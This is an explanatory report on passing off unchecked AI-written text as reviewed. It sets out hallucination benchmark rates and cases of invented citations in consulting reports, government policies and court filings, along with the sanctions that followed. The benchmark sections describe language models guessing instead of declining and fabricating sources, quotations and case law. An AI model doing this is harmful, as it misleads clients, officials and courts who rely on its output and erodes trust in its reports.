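# Unreviewed AI-Generated Documents: Cases, Norms and Standards of Checking

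## What it means to pass off unchecked AI text as reviewed

An unreviewed AI document is a text that a language model (an AI system that produces text in response to a request) largely wrote and that someone passes on as finished work without anyone having checked its substance. Suppose a manager asks an analyst for a report on the company's competitors. The analyst has a chatbot write it, skims the first page and emails all thirty pages under their own name. The report has tidy headings and sixty footnotes, one of which cites a figure from a 2024 survey by a trade association. The association exists, but it never ran the survey, and the manager has already copied the figure into a budget.

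Passing off unchecked AI text as reviewed means presenting a document in a way that implies someone checked its substance when nobody did. Review here means that a person read the text, checked its claims against the sources and understood it well enough to answer for it. An analyst's name, footnotes and a finished layout all suggest that this happened. Skimming the first page does not qualify, and neither does nominal review, where a supervisor signs off without examining the substance.

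The definition does not depend on whether the text is true. Even if the survey had been real and every figure correct, the report would still have been unreviewed, and its recipient would have been wrong about how much care had gone into it.

### Neighboring cases

The definition excludes the many people who write with AI and check the result. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, an essay proposing rules for the online forum LessWrong, sets a workable standard. It supports using AI as a writing aid, but requires anyone who posts a model's answer as their own contribution to first make sure that the references exist, that they say what the text claims, and that the whole makes sense.

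The same essay does not object to a labeled sample posted to show what a model would write, because readers know what it is. *Stop Sloppypasta*, an undated online guide to manners at work, is stricter. It objects even to a message that opens with "ChatGPT says", because the recipient must still work out whether the answer is correct and which part of it matters. That complaint about burden is fair, but a sender who says plainly that they have pasted raw output has misled nobody. A vaguer disclosure, such as "Prepared with the help of AI", is less informative because it could describe a report that its author checked line by line or one that its author never opened.

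Fraud differs in what the sender knows. A forger knows that the survey does not exist and wants the reader to believe it does, whereas the analyst does not know whether it exists. The distinction is less clear when senders know that language models invent sources and forward the text anyway. They have taken a risk with someone else's decision without disclosing it, though they have not lied about the survey.

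### What a checker looks for

Errors can take anywhere from a minute to an afternoon to catch. A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a case, study or quotation that does not exist, is usually the quickest, since a search for the title exposes it. Invented quotations take longer when the model has attributed them to a real person in a real publication, because the title search succeeds and the checker has to open the source and look for the words.

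A misdescribed source is even harder to catch. The study exists, and its authors and topic are given correctly, but the text misstates its content. The study may have covered a different country, or found a correlation that the text presents as a cause. Only someone who reads the relevant passage and understands it will notice.

Unsupported claims give the checker no source to open. In one example in *Stop Sloppypasta*, a colleague shares a five-page summary of competitors as personal research, with no dates, sources or current prices. The last problem is padding, which consists of sentences that tell the reader nothing even if they are true. Padding uses up the reader's time and surrounds the few claims that need checking with many that do not.

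Fluent prose makes all of these hard to see. A human writer who doesn't understand the subject tends to reveal it by misusing a term or writing around a number that should be stated. Text from a language model rarely shows such signs. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of factual knowledge, gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke. The right answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, and the sample wrong answer is 28.0 million. Either number would look plausible in a report on steelmaking. *Stop Sloppypasta* makes the related point that an expert's confident tone no longer helps a reader judge how much the sender knows, because anyone can now produce it.

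Training is part of the explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper published by OpenAI, shows that the statistical objective of a model's first training stage would lead it to generate errors even if the training text contained none. It argues that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one, because a system that generates text must in effect judge whether each candidate is valid. A model that always replies "I don't know" is an exception, but it could not write a report. Scoring makes the problem worse, because most tests give points only for correct answers and so reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

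### How often current models guess

The best public figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, though the figures need careful reading. Its AA-Omniscience test now has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, each with a short exact answer that is meant to be known only by experts. The models work without web search or documents, and the firm instructs them to answer only when confident, since declining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

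From these grades the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Of the questions a model didn't get right, the rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or coming close, so "guessing rate" would be a better name.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

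A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of answers are false. The firm also publishes accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) and a net score (correct minus incorrect answers per hundred questions). Together, these give a rough breakdown of the outcomes per hundred questions. The figures below are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
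| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy of any model on the test but still guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Because it misses fewer questions, it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 despite guessing at a higher rate. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on accuracy, which implies between 12 and 21 wrong answers per hundred questions. Models have improved quickly. The version of GPT-5 that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 got 39% right with a guessing rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per hundred. The firm has since replaced some of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

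These numbers do not carry over directly to the analyst's report. Commercial chatbots can usually search the web, which the test forbids, and most sentences in a report are easier than questions chosen to defeat the best models. But the test instructions allow models to decline, while a request for a thorough report with plenty of references discourages it. Results also depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that OpenAI's own announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and by the end of the afternoon 2%, for a model that Artificial Analysis put at 50%. Those figures cannot be measuring the same thing. A recipient cannot use any published percentage to work out how many of sixty footnotes are bad. The figures do show that the strongest models available still state wrong answers to specialist questions,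 even when instructed to hold back.

### When length and polish meant something

People passed on unread documents long before language models. Executives signed reports that their staff had written, and consultants reused boilerplate. But somebody had written them, and a long, well-made document was decent evidence that at least one person had spent days on the subject. Writing also usually took longer than reading, and the programmer Simon Willison, whom *Stop Sloppypasta* quotes, has made this a personal rule. He will not publish anything that takes longer to read than it took to write.

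Academic reviewers relied on the same evidence. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, says that they took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. This did little harm while writing well took a lot of work. Now, he argues, one author can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and neither length nor quality of writing separates good work from bad. Kostakos offers this as a provocation and cites no data for it, though the claim about how quickly manuscripts can be produced and read is easy to check with arithmetic.

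If the analyst's report is 10,000 words long, it comes to roughly 13,000 tokens, the fragments language models write in, which average about three quarters of an English word. Google's Gemini 4 Neon writes about 110 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and would finish in about two minutes. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort takes almost four minutes to start its answer and then writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so it would finish in about six minutes. Ten minutes is a reasonable allowance for the whole task, including writing the request and attaching the file.

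If a careful reader manages 250 words a minute, one reader needs 40 minutes, four times the ten minutes the analyst spent. Ten readers need six hours and forty minutes in total.

If the analyst had written the report by hand at 500 words an hour, it would have taken 20 hours, and thirty people would have had to read it in full to spend as much time combined. With a chatbot, the first person to read it in full spends more time on it than the analyst did. Even if each of the ten readers spends only a quarter of the full reading time, together they still spend 100 minutes, more than the analyst did.

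Checking the document also takes longer than reading it. At five minutes a footnote, checking all sixty takes the analyst five hours. If the analyst skips this and ten recipients each do it because none of them knows whether anyone else has, they spend fifty hours in total. More likely, none of them does it, and the budget relies on the survey in footnote 14 without anyone having checked it.

### Five views and the facts they depend on

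People disagree about what the writers and recipients of AI-generated text should do. Some hold that whoever signs a document must check it, whatever tool produced the draft. Others say that machine-written text must be labeled, because readers ordinarily take a text as some person's word and should know when it is not. A more permissive position, which some laws adopt with their own definitions of human review, is that a text needs no label once a person has examined it and accepted responsibility for it. Many recipients, including editors and others who face more text than they can read, think they may refuse unchecked material or limit how much they accept. Others, such as Kostakos, would judge the content regardless of who or what wrote it. He says that a language model drafted portions of his own paper and that the reader should not care.

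These positions rest partly on values, but they also make different bets about three matters of fact.

The arithmetic above assumes diligent readers. Researchers have surveyed workplaces to find out how much of a burden unchecked text actually places on the people who receive it. If the burden is small, refusing or rationing text is an overreaction, and judging each document on its content is practical.

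The duty to check a document before signing it and the proposal to let review replace a label both rest on the assumption that human checking catches errors. If conscientious reviewers miss most misdescribed sources, a signature guarantees much less than supporters of either position suppose.

If readers can tell whether a document was checked, senders who skip the checking will eventually damage their reputations, and formal rules matter less. If readers cannot tell, careful and careless senders produce documents that look the same, and every rule about signing or labeling depends on the honesty of the person it is meant to bind.

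## Reports and official documents published with invented sources

Consulting firms and governments have published reports that cite invented sources, like the one in the analyst's footnote 14. These cases are unusually well documented because the texts are public and the publisher often has to explain itself to a client, a parliament or a judge. Lawyers have also filed court papers that cite invented cases, and they answer for them under stricter rules. In the Australian and South African cases below, the issuers have admitted that staff used AI. In the KPMG and US cases, outsiders have inferred AI use from the errors, but the issuers have not confirmed it.

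### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia's employment department uses an IT system called the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalize jobseekers automatically. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to conduct an independent review of whether the system worked as intended. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, described widespread problems with the system.

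On 22 August a journalist at the Australian Financial Review sent the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had found in a Deloitte report. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) identifies the academic as Christopher Rudge. The department later released emails that include the list. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. A law journal article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either.

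Terry Carney did write an article on automation in social security, but Deloitte gave it the wrong title. Deloitte also used it to justify a point about modular system design, although Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Deloitte's report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte immediately apologized to the department and blamed poorly transcribed references. It explained the cause on 2 September in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance has released. According to the letter, Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, staff gave the tool a complete source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow the style guide. MyAssist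 ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, that are now well out of date. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Deloitte had written that it told the department what caused the errors, but Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, replied that at no point had anyone told the department that AI was the cause. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyze the system's computer code, and Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. On 14 October the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologized in a letter and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). In September the firm had described a review that missed errors, and in October it described a process that staff had skipped. Both accounts could be true if somebody looked over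 the reference list without opening the sources, which would be a nominal review.

Rishniw asked for the final installment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte also ran a second review under its chief risk officer and delivered a corrected report on 26 September. Deloitte had fixed the citations, revised the summary of the court case and added a note on the agreed use of AI to analyze code. Its list of changes has no entry for the AI use that caused the errors.

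Deloitte insisted that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That is plausible, since the job was mainly to compare software with the law. But it implies that the findings never depended on the sources cited beside them, although readers of the original footnotes would have assumed they did. Deloitte also said that AI wrote very little of the report, which would mean that in the best-known case of an unchecked AI report, the AI-generated part was mainly the bibliography.

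### KPMG's examples of AI at work

In October 2025 KPMG, another of the four large firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. The report, which no outside client had commissioned, summarized KPMG's annual study of customer experience and gave companies examples of how businesses in each country were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

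Eight months later GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, checked the KPMG report's 45 references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five were accurate. Another 28 had a false title, author or date, but GPTZero found a probable real source for each. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

The text citing these references had worse problems. GPTZero's expert compared 33 of the case studies with their likely sources and judged that 12 sources supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents to manage household energy. The closest source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish startup whose product works at an industrial scale. KPMG cited a 2019 press release for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway, but the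 release does not mention AI. In a Microsoft customer story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human staff.

GPTZero profits from findings like these, so confirmation from others matters. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. An organization knows whether it uses an AI system, so these denials are stronger evidence than a score from detection software.

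KPMG's spokesperson told reporters that the firm expects all staff to follow its AI guidelines, including human oversight to validate content and verify sources, as quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. The firm took the report down and opened an internal review, People Matters reported. Whether and how its staff used AI remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). GPTZero argues that a person would not paraphrase titles throughout a list or enter an article's subject as its author. This is good circumstantial evidence of AI use, and it fits GPTZero's further suspicion that nobody at KPMG double-checked the sources.

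Several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had repeated the report's claims before KPMG withdrew it. GPTZero also showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report in their answers.

### Two South African policy papers

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's 86-page draft national AI policy were fictitious. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the draft, Cabinet approved it, and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026 (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). The policy was meant to create an AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator and tax breaks for companies.

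The civil rights group Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems in South Africa's draft AI policy. News24 published the story on 25 April, and Malatsi withdrew the policy in a post on X on 26 April. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most plausible explanation for the fake sources was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He added that the failure was more than a technical issue and had compromised the draft's credibility. ITWeb (2026) reported that the formal withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette of 12 June.

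Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing on 26 May about the case. The department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT while editing the document and had told nobody. Its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, also said that the references came from a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chairperson pressed her on whether fake references from Chile had ended up in South African policy, she stopped short of confirming it. How the six references got into the policy is therefore not established.

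Malatsi told the committee that the department had learned of the problem only from the press. He accepted that the failure went beyond two people. When a member asked whether bringing in outside experts meant the government lacked the capacity to make policy in this field, he agreed that it did. A panel of seven unpaid experts is now advising on a new draft, which the department planned to publish for comment in January 2027, nine months after the first.

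A second South African department, Home Affairs, had the same problem on a larger scale. It had published a revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, also with Cabinet approval. News24 checked the 148 references and found that 102 were fake, allAfrica reported. The fakes were in a reference list appended to the paper (TechCentral, 2026). The department attributed them to AI and suspended two senior officials. It also hired two law firms to run the disciplinary hearings and to check every policy document it had written since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the issuers described here, only Home Affairs responded by having its earlier documents checked.

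### The US teen-pregnancy grant rules

False references carried the most legal weight in the American case. Congress funds local programs to prevent teen pregnancy, with $101 million for 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) distributes the money. By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programs that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. The other quarter pays for testing new ideas.

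On 23 June 2026 HHS published notices inviting applications under new conditions. Every funded program would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined roughly as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later the department ended existing grants. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organization sued in July.

One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited in support of body literacy and reported in a sworn declaration that five were not where the notices placed them. Two of the five appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three resembled articles published in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), the real articles did not support HHS's claims either. One that HHS had cited on adolescent decisions about sex was about sexually transmitted infections among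 adults with several partners.

On 19 August 2026, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked HHS from applying the new rules while the case continues. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the claims made, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

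The citations take up one passage of the judge's 61-page opinion, and they do not account for his decision to block the policy. He also found that the new conditions were too vague for grantees to follow, that HHS had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, and that it had changed its policy without acknowledging the change. He has not made a final decision, but he found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He left the canceled grants canceled because he was unsure that his court had the power to restore them. His only evidence of AI use was the pattern of errors.

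The government said little in response. Its lawyers wrote that they could not fully discuss the merits on an emergency timetable. At the hearing they suggested that not every program would have to cover body literacy, but the judge rejected this because the department's own notices required it. HHS did not reply to the Washington Post's request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026). As of 1 September it had not appealed.

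In May 2025, thirteen months before HHS published the grant notices, the White House released the "MAHA Report", a report on children's health led by the HHS secretary. The Washington Post found that several of the studies it cited did not exist and that at least 21 of its 522 footnotes linked to dead pages. The White House press secretary described the problems as formatting issues.

### Where a check would have caught the errors

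| Document | Faulty references | AI use | Who found the errors | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte report, July 2025 | At least three works that do not exist and one misused article | Admitted | An academic, through a newspaper | Partial refund, corrected report |
| KPMG report, October 2025 | 40 of 45 inaccurate or untraceable | Inferred | A seller of checking software | Report withdrawn |
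| South African AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 fictitious | Admitted | A civil rights group and a newspaper | Policy withdrawn, two officials suspended |
| South African immigration white paper, 2026 | 102 of 148 fake | Accepted by the department | A newspaper | Two officials suspended, past documents under audit |
| US grant notices, June 2026 | 5 of 7 not as cited | Inferred | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Rules blocked, partly on other grounds |

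No issuer in the table found its own errors, and neither did the documents' ordinary recipients, such as the Australian department that paid for the Deloitte report or the Cabinet that approved two South African papers. The people who found them had a special reason to look: an academic knew the literature, a company was selling a checking tool, and a lawyer was trying to defeat the policy.

The checks they made took little time. At five minutes a reference, looking up the seven articles in the HHS notices takes 35 minutes, and looking up KPMG's 45 references takes less than four hours. Finding out that a book is in no catalog also takes little expertise.

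Deloitte's check would have been even easier. Its staff say they gave the tool a complete list of sources, so they could have compared the tool's output with that list to find any invented titles. If the false titles were already on the original list, the problem started earlier than the firm's letter suggests, and each source should have been checked when somebody first wrote it down. KPMG could have emailed each company and asked whether its case study was right.

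More people handled the South African drafts than any of the other documents. The AI policy went through drafting, internal review and Cabinet approval without anyone catching a false reference. Ministers are unlikely to look up footnotes, and they had good reason to assume that the department had done so. Each further approval made the policy look more thoroughly checked, although it added nobody who opened the sources. Malatsi told the committee that institutions should be able to check what staff submit, and not depend on staff to disclose AI use.

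Deloitte had trained the whole team to check AI output against source materials, and KPMG's guidelines called for verification. At both consulting firms, somebody either did not follow the rules or checked too carelessly to notice false titles. The South African communications department was less prepared. Its officials blamed weak verification processes, among other things, and it promised formal rules on disclosure and checking only after the scandal. The review process for the HHS notices is not publicly known.

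A false reference never quite proves that a language model wrote it, because a person can also misremember a title or invent one. It does prove that nobody opened the source, because no such source exists. The KPMG and HHS cases, where AI use is inferred rather than admitted, are therefore weaker evidence about AI than the Deloitte case, but equally good evidence about checking.

### What the known cases leave out

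Invented references are overrepresented among known failures because they are the easiest to find and prove. A supposed author can say she never wrote the book, but an issuer accused of misdescribing a real study can dispute the interpretation.

The way people look for errors adds to the imbalance. GPTZero found the KPMG report with an automated search for false citations, which would have missed a report with sound references and wrong conclusions. Journalists and lawyers look at documents that are public, footnoted and important enough to attack. None of them would see an internal memo that misled a manager into a bad purchase.

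The resulting distortion can be large. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose that among a thousand unchecked reports, 50 contain an invented reference and 200 contain only misdescribed sources. If outsiders catch 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public will hear about ten reports with invented references and two with misdescribed sources, although the second kind is four times as common.

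Systematic counts avoid some of this because they do not depend on a scandal. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a search of biomedical papers that found more than 4,000 fabricated references. The analysis gives a rate, which the cases above cannot, but only for invented references. Ordinary citation errors are far more common. Earlier reviews found them in about one in four references in medical journal articles, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, and hardly any of them become news. A wrong date or page number is therefore poor evidence of AI use, much weaker than a reference to a paper that does not exist.

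People found the subtler errors in these cases because they were already examining the documents closely. The list that informed the Australian department of the nonexistent books also included the misuse of Carney's article. Talmor's side learned what the real articles were about while trying to find the ones HHS had cited. GPTZero compared KPMG's claims with their sources after its software had flagged the bibliography.

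A report with sixty working links would not have drawn this scrutiny. Most of the references in KPMG's list already lead to real pages that a reader could mistake for support. Models that search the web can supply real links more reliably than the models Deloitte used, but a real link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

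## The view that whoever signs must check

People who hold this view think that whoever signs a document is responsible for everything in it, whether the signer, a junior colleague or a language model wrote the draft. They therefore see no need for separate rules for AI. Courts have the most experience with this principle, because lawyers must sign what they file and judges can punish them when it is false.

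### Why the tool should not matter

A nonexistent precedent misleads a judge equally whether a chatbot invented it or a lawyer misremembered it. A rule that covers only AI text also needs a definition of AI, which will become outdated, and proof that the author used AI, which outsiders could not get in the KPMG and HHS cases. Under a rule that whoever signs must check, the judge only has to find out whether the precedent exists.

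Having the signer check also saves work. If the analyst in the opening example had checked the document once, ten recipients would not each have had to do the same. The signer can also ask whoever wrote the draft where a claim came from. And making one named person responsible prevents partners, associates and paralegals from passing the blame down to a program that no court can punish.

One objection is that a signature promises a check but doesn't show that one took place. Supporters reply that penalties make the promise credible. That is true only if someone discovers the false promises and the penalties are severe enough to matter. Courts now have more than three years of experience with both detection and penalties.

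### What a lawyer's signature certifies

An early case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in federal court in New York that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research but was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca had not read any of the cases. When the judge ordered them to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that existing rules required lawyers to ensure the accuracy of their filings.

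The main rule he applied was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and other paper filed with the court, and a party who has no lawyer must sign personally. By signing the paper, filing it or later arguing from it, that person certifies four things:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as causing delay.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
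- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's facts have a similar basis.

The signer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who researched properly does not break the rule by losing the argument, but one who sincerely trusted a chatbot has no defense if looking up the case would have exposed the error. An invented precedent fails the second item because, as Castel put it, a fake opinion is not existing law. The rule also covers later arguing from the paper, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a false citation after someone has spotted the mistake certifies it again.

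An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw the paper. A judge can act without that delay by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the signer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The penalty may be no heavier than needed to deter the signer and others in the same position. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, the signer's firm shares responsibility.

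Each signer is separately responsible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers for the company Lexos had violated the rule by signing papers with invented and misdescribed authorities. It released one from further sanctions and penalized the other four in proportion to what each had done.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organization, issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but most states have modeled their binding conduct rules on the ABA's. The opinion bases every duty on rules that predate chatbots. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently, keep client information confidential, and review AI output, including its citations, before filing it. They may bill clients for the time the review takes. Managers must set clear policies on which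 AI uses their firm permits.

The ABA wrote that how thoroughly a lawyer must check "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026). A lawyer with a better tool might therefore claim to need less checking. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected something close to that in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. Counsel had used CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the research service Westlaw, and the judges wrote that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. They removed him from the case without pay, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material.

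The High Court of England and Wales recognised the same duty in June 2025, although England and Wales has no Rule 11, in a judgment on two cases it heard together. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against Haringey council. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 citations a solicitor filed were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI.

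The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would if they relied on a trainee's research. The court listed its possible responses, from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt, but chose not to start proceedings. The judges wrote that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

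### Leiske v. Kidd

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware lawyer did not read the cases even after he was told of the errors. The dispute was over advance payment of legal fees, in the Court of Chancery, which handles Delaware's corporate cases. The judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), gives the dates.

The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, signed by Richard Rollo of the firm Richards, Layton & Finger. On 27 January the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, in a letter filed with a corrected brief, Rollo's side admitted that it had revised the text with generative AI and filed it without verifying the citations. It attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

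The corrected brief still contained the false statements, without the quotation marks. One of them cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people legally bound to act in a company's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the company's. Vice Chancellor Lori Will looked up the decision and found that it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

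The edit turned a fabricated quotation into a misdescribed source, which a search for the quoted words could no longer expose.

When the defendants pointed this out, the plaintiffs' side insisted that the cited cases were real and supported the argument. They complained that the defendants should have raised the matter privately first, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations. She held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

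By then the plaintiffs had won the fee dispute. Deloitte had defended its Australian report by saying that the false references did not affect its findings, and a lawyer in Rollo's position could have made much the same argument. The court treated the signature as covering both a conclusion and the support offered for it.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without looking at the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. Because of those safeguards, Will found exceptional circumstances and spared the firm. Rollo, who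 later accepted full responsibility, paid $2,500 himself.

Supporters of personal responsibility can be satisfied with that result, but it weakens any hope that training will solve the problem, since few lawyers at the firm can have known more about AI errors than he did. The defendants' lawyers exposed the brief in five days, partly because they had a strong reason to read it closely, and most reports and memos have no such reader.

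### State v. Smith and errors without AI

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court applied the same duty to a lawyer who denied having used AI. Two cases cited in her brief for a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, did not exist. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), she admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the cases got into the brief, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write the section that cited them. Without deciding whether she was right, the court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

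In March, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the lawyer's brief had 57 defective citations. The court held that a lawyer's obligations of candor, competence and diligence "remain the same" with or without AI, as quoted by Legal AI Governance, a site that tracks state rules.

Denials of AI use are sometimes true. In an American case involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, the judge first suspected AI because whole case names, dates and courts were wrong. Charlotin records that the judge later accepted a technical audit that traced the errors to a human source. A rule aimed at AI would not have applied after that finding, but it was still an open question whether anyone had checked the citations.

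### The range of sanctions

On 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database included 587 US decisions involving a lawyer. Vaquill counted 158 that recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000, and 116 that recorded a professional sanction. Most of the rest ended in milder outcomes, such as warnings and orders to explain. The cases below, from Vaquill and other sources, show the range of outcomes.

| Case | What the lawyer did | Outcome |
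|---|---|---|
| Delaware federal case, 2026 | Received a brief at the last minute, then took responsibility for its errors | Breach of conduct rules, no fine |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Stood by invented cases and misled the court | $5,000 |
| Massachusetts insurance case, 2026 | Relied on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings | Removal from the case, costs of up to $10,000 |
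| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted the fake cases but kept their statements of law | $110,204 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the errors | $2,500 for each lawyer, six-month suspension from that court |
| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Found the errors, stayed silent and blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| *Prososki v. Regan*, 2026 | Filed 57 defective citations | Appeal dismissed, lawyer suspended |
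| Ohio disciplinary case, 2026 | Was dishonest about four invented cases, among other violations | Indefinite suspension |

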